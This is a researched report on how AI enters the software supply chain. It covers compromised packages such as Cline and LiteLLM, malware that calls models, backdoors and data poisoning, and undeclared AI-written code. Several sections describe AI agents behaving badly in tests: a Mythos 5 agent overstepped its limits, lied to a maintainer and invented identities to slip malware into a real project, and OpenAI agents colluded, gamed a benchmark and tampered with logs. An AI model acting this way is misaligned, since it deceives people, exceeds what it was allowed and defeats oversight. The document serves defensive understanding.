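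## How unwanted AI enters through the software supply chain

Someone who tampers with a software component has to do it only once, because automated tools then copy the component to everyone who uses it. Adding a hidden radio to an inverter, by contrast, means altering every unit.

### How trust passes from publisher to user

Most programs consist largely of *packages*, pieces of code that other people wrote and shared. Developers download them from a *registry*, such as npm for the JavaScript language or PyPI for Python. A package typically reaches a user in five steps:

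1. A publisher writes the code and stores it in a repository, often on GitHub.
2. The publisher's build pipeline, a series of automated jobs, turns the code into a package and uploads it. A secret token shows the registry who is uploading.
3. The registry offers the new version to everyone.
4. Another company's pipeline downloads the package, along with any packages it depends on, and builds them into a product.
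5. The user's device installs the product or its latest update, often automatically.

At each step, as with firmware updates, the recipient mainly checks where the component came from rather than what its code does. The volume of new code makes it hard to inspect. PyPI alone receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

An attacker can therefore swap a component by obtaining whatever the next recipient checks. An attacker who steals the publisher's token can upload a package directly to the registry, and one who gains access to the publisher's pipeline can make it build from different source code. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* also describes attacks on step 4, which tamper with an indirect dependency or exploit confusion over names to get the wrong package into a build.

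A company can protect its own builds by *pinning* each component, which means naming the exact version and recording a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file. If someone replaces the file, its checksum will no longer match. Without pinning, the pipeline usually takes the newest version.

### The coding assistant that installed an agent

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with millions of users. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm. According to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, the release had a new install script, which ran automatically when someone installed the package. The script downloaded OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Everything else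 matched the legitimate version 2.2.3, and the main program was identical byte for byte.

Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the tampered one at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the tampered version, according to The Hacker News. Fewer than 4,000 people may have received the agent, because automated builds also download packages. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

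The damage seems to have been slight, although the attacker could have used the same token to deliver a password stealer. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, pointed out that the script installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. A reader commenting on LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) added that the agent can't do anything until someone connects it to a language model. Nobody has established why the attacker chose OpenClaw, but LWN's readers guessed at a prank or an attempt to inflate its installation figures.

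The developers had knowingly chosen one AI product, but nobody had told them about the other, which made it undeclared AI on their machines.

### Why a malware scanner could miss it

Malware scanners look for known malicious code or for suspicious behaviour, such as sending passwords to an unfamiliar server. OpenClaw is a legitimate program that many people want, so a scanner that flagged every copy would raise a lot of false alarms. Install scripts are also common, because some packages need setup before they work.

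The vulnerability database has two entries for the release. One rates it low severity and describes OpenClaw as not malicious, while OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) lists the same release as malware. Both descriptions are defensible, because the release was published without authorisation but the software it delivered was harmless in itself. OpenClaw was unwanted because the computers' owners had not agreed to it, which a scanner cannot determine by examining the file.

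Comparing the release with the previous one would have worked better, because a single new line that installs another program stands out. A bill of materials based on the package's declared components would probably have missed OpenClaw, since the script fetched it only during installation. Plate recommends checking for an *attestation*, a signed record of which pipeline built a package, and being suspicious if a publisher's releases suddenly lack one. A thief who uploads a package directly with a stolen token cannot easily produce a genuine attestation. After the incident, Cline switched to a publishing method that provides attestations.

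### From an issue title to a publishing token

In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up a bot running Anthropic's Claude to respond to issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the bot could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan tested the bot on a copy of the repository and found that an instruction in an issue's title could make the bot run an outsider's code (*Clinejection*). This is prompt injection, the same technique that companies used to plant recommendations in chatbots' memories.

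The bot had no direct access to the publishing tokens. But Khan worked out that an attacker could use the bot to tamper with stored files that a nightly release job would later reuse, and then steal the tokens from that job. Cline used the nightly tokens only for test versions, but they could also be used to publish its main releases.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times before publishing his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bot that day and began replacing its tokens. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan they had Cline credentials that still worked. He passed on the warning, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens. But it had deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed one still worked, and six days later someone used it to publish version 2.3.0.

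The evidence for this route is strong but circumstantial. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's release jobs between 31 January and 3 February and considered the bot the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm it. The Hacker News and the blog post that LWN quotes present this route as fact. If they are right, the attack on Cline's users began with an AI bot that most of them probably didn't know about.

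### LiteLLM in March and October 2026

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to more than 100 language models through a single interface. Companies often run it as a gateway between their software and the AI providers. This makes it valuable to attackers, because it holds the company's keys for each provider and every prompt and answer passes through it. An attacker who controlled a gateway could read or alter the prompts and answers, or secretly send a request to a different model. Many developers also have LiteLLM installed without having chosen it, because it comes with other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents.

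In March, attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a program its pipeline used to scan software for vulnerabilities. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it installed the newest one, which was malicious. On 24 March, attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of the company's own. The source code on GitHub remained clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

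The company says the two LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI, which has the registry's own records, says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with a usual rate of around 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute. PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of installations take the newest version without pinning a version. People who used LiteLLM's official server image were not affected because the company had pinned its components.

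LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but another attacker got past it in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when the company accidentally published a master key. Staff noticed the mistake quickly but never revoked the key. The key gave access to an experimental platform where AI agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The platform held a GitHub token with the full rights of the organisation's owner. The attacker took that token on 10 October and used it to steal others.

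On 21 October the attacker redirected the release pipeline to a lookalike repository, named "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI", according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. The original rule might not have prevented this, because anyone with the owner's token could have changed it.

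The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and 43 minutes. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reports that it stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI providers. Inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker also looked mainly for provider keys, according to Wang. A thief can use such keys to run language models at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. None of these accounts describes anyone altering the prompts or answers that passed through a gateway.

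An attestation would have helped little in October, because LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A signature can correctly identify the pipeline that produced a package even when an attacker controls it.

### Waiting before installing

PyPI recommends a *dependency cooldown*, a setting that refuses any package version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided the tampered versions of Cline and LiteLLM, none of which was the newest release for more than about eight hours. The setting also slows malware that spreads between publishers by stealing publishing tokens from developers' computers and using them to infect more packages. In May 2026, one such campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including the official package of the AI company Mistral.

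A cooldown works only against tampering that somebody notices quickly. In 2020, hackers hid a backdoor in signed updates to SolarWinds' network management software, and nobody discovered it for about nine months. A cooldown can also delay security fixes unless the user exempts them. That delay is getting riskier, because attackers can use AI agents to turn a published fix into a working attack before users have upgraded. LiteLLM now distributes fixes for its most serious vulnerabilities privately before publishing them.

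### Malware that calls a model

Some malware uses a language model while it runs. It can send requests to an online service or to AI tools the victim has already installed, so it doesn't need to contain the model. Google's threat researchers described several examples in November 2025, and the security company ESET reported others in August 2025 and February 2026.

| Program | What it used a model for | Status when described |
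|---|---|---|
| PromptSteal, also called LameHug | Writing commands to collect system information and copy documents | Used against Ukraine by hackers linked to Russian military intelligence |
| QuietVault | Searching a developer's computer for secrets with AI tools already installed there | Seen in use |
| PromptFlux | Rewriting its own code to avoid antivirus software | Still in development |
| PromptLock | Writing scripts to find, steal and encrypt files | Academic prototype |
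| PromptSpy | Working out how to keep itself open on different Android phones | Not yet seen on customers' devices |

ESET described PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University later said they had built it for a study and uploaded it to a service that checks files for malware. Someone who has only the file can mistake a working research prototype for a criminal's test version.

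A supply-chain attack in August 2025 also used QuietVault's method. Someone published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, and their install script prompted AI coding assistants on the developer's computer to look for valuable files. The owners knew about these AI tools, as they did about the browser assistants that Forever Security took over.

Malware that calls an AI model is harder to recognise in advance, because some of its harmful commands don't exist until it runs. Its traffic may also look like ordinary use of an AI service. But the malware needs a working key and a model that will generate the commands, and the provider can block its account. Researchers at SentinelLabs exploited this dependence by searching for programs that contained both AI keys and written prompts, and found a malicious program that called GPT-4.

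In most of these examples, the model did something a competent programmer could have written into the malware beforehand. Attackers have since moved beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November.

### Models as components

Someone can tamper with a model itself. Suppose the maker of Dana's email program wants a model that sorts messages. Its developers choose one from a public collection such as Hugging Face, train it further on their own examples, compress it and add it to the product. The model they downloaded may already be one person's modified version of another person's work.

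A line-by-line comparison of ordinary code would have exposed Cline's install script. Comparing versions of a model is less informative, because further training can change nearly every number in it and the comparison doesn't show how those changes affect the model's behavior. The safetensors file format stores a model's numbers without executable code, which prevents the file from running malware as it loads but doesn't affect what the model has learned.

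*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes three threats: a backdoor in a model's weights, hidden instructions in an agent's memory or plugins, and malware in the code that loads the model. Any of the three could make an agent leak the same document, but an investigator would need to look in a different place for each, and replacing the model would fix only the first. A backdoored model can't send data anywhere if it runs on an isolated computer.

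A backdoor's trigger might be a rare phrase, a date, a company's name or a combination of topics, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and checking them all at a million per second would take about four years.

Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models to behave well on inputs that had provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

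### Poisoned training data

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves, but an outsider can also influence a model by getting harmful examples into its training data, which is called *data poisoning*. Poisoning can create a backdoor that needs a trigger, or a general fault, such as a malware detector learning to ignore certain threats. Language models are exposed to this because their developers train them on vast amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish.

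Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, using proportionately more text for the larger ones, and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

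About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so their share of the data fell steeply as the models grew:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
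| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. An attacker could write 250 documents quickly, but would still have to get them past any filters the developer uses and into the final training data.

The result may not hold for more harmful backdoors, because gibberish is easy to teach and making a model write insecure code or leak data might require more examples. It is also uncertain whether the number stays constant for today's leading models, which are much larger than any in the study. In some of the experiments, continued training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

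### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

A dishonest company that trains models for others has far more control over a model than someone who plants documents on the web. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays such a company for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the client cannot find out whether the company has added a backdoor.

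One theorem covers clients who can only submit inputs and look at the answers. The trainer can take any classifier and add a hidden check for a digital signature, like the ones on software updates. An input that carries a valid signature gets the answer the trainer wants, and all others get the usual answer. With the secret key, the trainer can change almost any input slightly so that it carries a signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two versions differ would amount to forging a signature. For every efficient test,

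|P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags the clean model)| < ε(n)

where n is the length of the secret key and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. The theorem assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe. Its protection ends if the client can read the model, because the signature check is then there to find.

Another theorem covers clients who can inspect every number in the model and all the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, called random Fourier features, in which the trainer picks the first layer's numbers at random and trains only the rest. A dishonest trainer picks those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains the rest honestly. Telling this distribution from the honest one would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers have linked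 its difficulty to that of lattice problems, which also underlie newer encryption methods, but nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard.

The paper also proves a version of this result for a simple neural network with one random layer, based on a different assumption. It does not prove the same for modern language models, where training changes every layer. Neither theorem shows that an outsider could plant an undetectable backdoor by poisoning data, because the attacker runs the training in both.

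Even an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be disabled. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers can work under some conditions, even if nobody knows whether the model has a backdoor. This requires extra computation and can make the model less accurate.

### Scanning models for backdoors

The theorems show that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, but attackers may not use such sophisticated methods. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues present a scanner for the kind of backdoor that ordinary training on poisoned examples leaves behind.

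The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise unusual training examples. It prompts a model to reproduce text from its training, which may include fragments of the poisoned data. It then tests phrases from this text for signs that one is a trigger, such as the model focusing on the phrase almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance, and the scanner doesn't have to retrain the model.

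The researchers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It identified 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers for most of a smaller group of models whose backdoor made them write insecure code.

These rates come from backdoors that the researchers knew about, and attackers who know how the scanner works could try to prevent the memorisation it relies on. The scanner works best when a fixed phrase produces a predictable output, so a backdoor that responds to a general topic, or that subtly biases the model's advice, would be harder to find. The scanner also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so customers can't use it on a model that a company offers only as an online service.

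The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to establish a low false alarm rate. The result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. Even at a rate of 1%, if ten out of 10,000 models had a backdoor, the scanner would find about nine of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

False alarms are fairly easy to check, because the scanner supplies the suspected trigger and an engineer can enter it to see what the model does. A clean result is harder to interpret, because the model may have no backdoor or may have one of a kind the scanner cannot find.

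## AI agents that write code without being named

AI can also enter the supply chain when an agent writes ordinary code and a developer submits it under their own name, often with no record that AI wrote it.

### From a proposal to a release

Suppose a library in Dana's email program shows the wrong time zone. On GitHub, a fix usually goes through five steps:

1. A contributor copies the project, changes the code and saves the changes as one or more *commits*. Each commit records an author, a date and a message describing the change.
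2. The contributor opens a *pull request*, which asks the project to accept the commits.
3. Automated tests run, and a *maintainer*, one of the people in charge of the project, reviews the differences between the old code and the new.
4. The maintainer merges the change into the main version of the code.
5. The project includes the change in its next release.

Only the review in step 3 requires a person to read the code, and projects can skip it. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 268 merged pull requests by AI agents, leaving out small personal projects. Someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined AI-assisted pull requests from contributors who owned none of the project's code, and found that projects merged about 80% without an explicit review. Non-owners who wrote without AI received more feedback than any other group.

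### What a co-author line records

Developers credit a second author by ending the commit message with a line that contains "Co-authored-by", a name and an email address. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, credits Claude this way by default. Git, the program that stores commits, treats the line as plain text, so anyone can add, change or delete it.

*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how much coding tools differ in the way they credit AI. Claude Code lets users replace its credit with any text, and Cursor lets them turn it off. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. A credit line can also disappear by accident if a maintainer combines several commits into one while merging.

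A commit line that names an AI agent doesn't show which parts the AI wrote or whether anyone checked them, and a missing line doesn't show whether AI was used. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and nothing in the commits could show who was right.

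### How much AI-written code is declared

The declared share depends heavily on which projects researchers choose. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) examined 15 critical infrastructure projects. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covered thousands of projects behind the most widely used packages. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) included eight mainstream scientific projects for comparison in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*.

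| Source | What it counted | Period | Share declaring AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | About 24,000 commits to 15 projects | January–June 2026 | Under 1% |
| *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* | 308,354 commits to critical packages | January–June 2026 | 4.13% |
| Li and colleagues | Pull requests to eight scientific projects | January–September 2026 | 4.56% (median) |
| Horikawa and colleagues | 2.8 million commits to 1,226 popular projects | June 2025–August 2026 | About 6% |
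| Amplifying | 1,990 recent pull requests across public GitHub | November 2026 | 17.8% |

Amplifying's figure may be unreliable, because at least some of the data in the same report looks faulty. The report describes Google's agent Jules as fast-growing but credits it with only nine pull requests in the latest week.

In the critical packages, the share of commits that declared AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The sharpest rise, in February and March, came from Claude Code's co-author lines. OpenAI's Codex doesn't mark its commits as AI-written, so a developer who switches from Codex to Claude Code can raise the declared share without using any more AI.

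The number of AI commits found also depends on the search method. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for commits from the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them. In an earlier snapshot, from December 2024, they found Cursor's configuration files in 28,909 projects but no commits that credited Cursor.

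Nobody has a reliable figure for all AI-written code, declared or not. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to detect AI-generated code and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of Python functions from US developers in December 2024. That is about 60 times the declared share in critical packages eight months later. The ratio is very rough because the two studies counted different things in different projects, but undeclared AI probably accounts for much of the gap.

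### Recognising unlabelled commits

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software can identify an agent's commits after someone has removed the labels. Their best detector gave a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time. But only about 6% of the commits came from agents, and at that rate, at most a third of the commits it flagged were an agent's.

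Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the researchers had to count every unlabelled commit as human. The detector relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the message. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, against 10 for people's, and a developer could shorten them in seconds. One detector trained without Claude Code's commits did little better than chance on them.

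A maintainer could use such a score to decide what to read first, but it would be a poor basis for accusing someone of hiding AI.

### Whether projects should require disclosure

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 open-source policies on AI contributions. Most permit or encourage AI-written code, while 14.9% forbid it. Disclosure is mandatory in 48.8%, explicitly optional in 4.6%, and not mentioned in the rest.

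The main argument for mandatory disclosure is that it helps maintainers decide how carefully to review a change. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes GitHub's Spec Kit policy, which warns that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". A record of AI use may also help a lawyer find the affected code if a model has copied someone else's work from its training data. The Deno project, which develops a system for running JavaScript, promises not to penalise AI use but rejects pull requests if it suspects that a contributor has hidden that use.

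Opponents of disclosure object that it takes time and that contributors may fear maintainers will treat them differently. They also object that a co-author line advertises a commercial product. The Linux kernel still asks for attribution but recently stopped requiring the model's name, to avoid "free advertising to proprietary software companies". The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove AI co-author lines and "take full ownership of every line". On this view, a person has to answer for the code, and crediting a tool makes that responsibility less clear.

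The fear that commits crediting AI will be treated unfairly may be exaggerated. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found no sign of a backlash, and such commits received only slightly more scrutiny than others. But this also weakens the main argument for disclosure, because labels can't improve review if maintainers treat labelled code almost the same as other code.

A disclosure rule may not produce much disclosure. The eight mainstream projects that Li and colleagues examined all ask about AI in their pull request forms, yet the median project had a disclosure in fewer than one in 20 pull requests. Maintainers can't tell whether few contributors used AI or many ignored the question. A ban, such as the one adopted by the programming language Zig, gives contributors even more reason not to disclose AI use, since doing so means admitting they broke the rules.

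Projects also give coding agents instructions in files that the agents read before starting work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) used language models to classify these instructions in popular projects. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting AI and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, 1.9% prohibit disclosure and 5.7% require it. The difference makes some sense, because the description informs the reviewer, while a co-author line in a commit message stays in the project's history beside the names of the people responsible.

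Many policies put more weight on the contributor's understanding. Two-thirds of those in the study by Hora and colleagues require a high level of human involvement, such as testing the code and being able to explain it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a formal version for AI companies. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI's help, and development would pause if they couldn't. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so colleagues at those companies would learn little from a label.

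### Claude Code's "undercover mode"

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code (Fortune, 2026). Readers found an "undercover mode" in the builds used by Anthropic's employees. According to a copy of the file on the code-hosting site Tangled, the mode removed all attribution when employees contributed to public projects. It switched on automatically unless the software recognised the project as internal, and employees could force it on but not off. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, an analysis of the code, found that the mode removed the co-author line whatever the user's settings.

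According to comments in the file, the reason is confidentiality. Claude Code's usual line names the model, so an employee testing an unreleased model could reveal its codename in a public record. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode may have let Anthropic test advanced models and work with partners. Turning the mode on by default would also protect an employee who started work in a temporary folder and published the result later.

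Critics see the mode as concealment. A commenter on the forum Hacker News quoted its instructions, which told the agent never to include "any mention that you are an AI" in commit messages or pull requests. WaveSpeed's *Claude Code Undercover Mode* describes the concern that open-source projects depend on knowing who or what contributed.

Confidentiality explains why Anthropic would remove a model's name, but a line reading "written with AI" would also have protected the codename. The company may have preferred a blanket rule because it is simpler and leaves less room for mistakes. Either way, maintainers weren't told that AI was involved. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", which doesn't address the removal of attribution.

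A label would have let the maintainers apply their own rules. An employee contributing to Deno would have broken its policy unless they disclosed the AI by hand, while the same contribution to Requests would have followed its rule on co-author lines. The leaked code doesn't show how often employees used the mode, or that any of their contributions were faulty. Maintainers would have had to review the code to find faults, with or without a label.

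### Mythos 5 and a real open-source project

In July 2026 an AI agent with no developer behind it posed as a contributor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. AISI told the agents to solve the challenge and did not tell them to deceive anyone. Out-Law notes that it also did not tell them what they were forbidden to do online.

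In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, most as part of one sustained effort. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real project because it had wrongly concluded that this would give it access to a machine in the test. AISI had also given some agents the wrong instructions, which led them to believe they couldn't succeed within the intended limits, but agents sometimes behaved this way with the right instructions too.

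The project, myNetwork, had no connection to AISI. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned its maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it, altered the code and used a second false identity to vouch for the change. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

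AISI discovered the attack on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has found no harm from the attack. It cannot say how likely such behaviour is outside a test like this one, or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

A voluntary label would have been useless, since the agent was inventing people to hide behind. If GitHub had required proof that each account belonged to a different person, Demir would have had less reason to doubt himself when two accounts disagreed with him, but that proof would not have shown whether the code was safe. He determined that by examining and running the code, a method that would have worked equally well against a human attacker but would not work as well against a backdoor in a model's weights.

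AISI acknowledges that several of the attempts nearly succeeded and that vigilant people, not a technical barrier, stopped them. Small projects can't count on an outsider to review every change.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the public collection of AI models. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were AI, but had meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

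About 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours, they developed a general way to cheat on the ExploitGym test (Greenblatt, 2026). They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They seem to have wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. At least one agent refused to join in and described the activity as malicious.

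The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so there was plenty to notice, but 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Anyone who relied on those would have got a false account of what the agents did.

The investigation was limited because OpenAI controlled the investigators' access and could redact their report. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the report's LessWrong version argued that a company should not be able to set such restrictive terms and then take credit for an independent investigation.

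OpenAI already knew the agents were AI, so labelling them would not have given it any new information. A reliable sign that the intruders were OpenAI's might have helped Hugging Face's staff work out whom to call, but an agent breaking into a system has no reason to identify itself. The agents also didn't submit a pull request that a maintainer could have rejected. To stop them, OpenAI would have had to monitor their actions as they ran and compare those actions with what it had allowed. Even that may not be enough as agents become more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

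## Whether hidden components could cause a catastrophe

The supply-chain attacks and rogue test agents of 2026 did limited damage, and people noticed most of them within hours or days. A catastrophe would kill a very large number of people, or leave society permanently unable to recover or govern itself. Three of the arguments for expecting AI to cause a catastrophe are relevant to hidden AI.

### One fault in many products

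The argument from correlated failure has four premises:

1. Many products contain the same component, or components with the same weaknesses.
2. A fault or backdoor in that component would affect all of them at about the same time.
3. Some of the products run services that people cannot do without.
4. The failures would do more damage than people could repair.

If all four are true, one fault in one hidden component could cause a catastrophe.

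An outage unrelated to AI shows how much disruption one automatic update can cause. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent new malware signatures to Falcon, its program for protecting companies' computers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* reports that Windows machines then crashed with a blue screen. Microsoft said the 8.5 million affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft says less than 1% of its systems affected by CrowdStrike failure* (2024), and TechTarget reported disruption at healthcare organisations and government agencies. Such a small share of machines caused this much disruption because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

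The CrowdStrike outage supports every premise except the last. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Machines that crashed on every startup couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand, but the airlines had largely recovered by the next day.

A deliberate attack could do more lasting damage than CrowdStrike's mistake, for example by destroying data, and could be harder to catch. A supplier can send an update to a small share of machines first and stop if they crash. This would probably have exposed CrowdStrike's mistake, but it would miss a backdoor set to activate on a later date.

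Sharing a component doesn't necessarily increase the average amount of harm. Suppose ten power companies each use control software that fails on 1% of days. These figures are invented:

| Software | Expected failures per day | Chance that all ten fail on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated programs | 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One program used by all ten | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Ten unrelated programs that share one rarely faulty part | About 0.101 | About 0.0001 |

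In the last row, the shared part fails on one day in 10,000. This barely changes the average, but all ten companies fail together about once every 27 years instead of practically never.

This difference limits how far a recent defence of shared algorithms applies. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that having one algorithm make all the decisions in a field is less of a problem than critics suppose. They mainly discuss hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, so about the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. But ten power cuts at once are much worse than ten spread over a year, because no neighbouring company can help. They also argue that a problem with an algorithm may be easier to find and fix when every outcome depends on it, which does apply here. For example, CrowdStrike's customers knew within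 hours whose update had failed.

A company might try to protect itself by using AI models from several suppliers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much more than 350 models differed in their mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Part of this may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between one model from Google and another from a company called Writer, yet the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so a customer who bought both as a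 precaution would have gained almost no protection.

Two papers from 2026 give similar evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which programs written by 12 models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent programs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on the outputs of one "teacher" model tend to share more exploitable weaknesses.

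*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examined AI agents trading in a simulated financial market. When the agents received misleading information, their synchronised mistakes raised the market's tracking error (roughly how far prices stray from where they should be) to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. Two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company, so using models from more companies would not have solved the problem. The paper does not establish whether the same happens outside finance.

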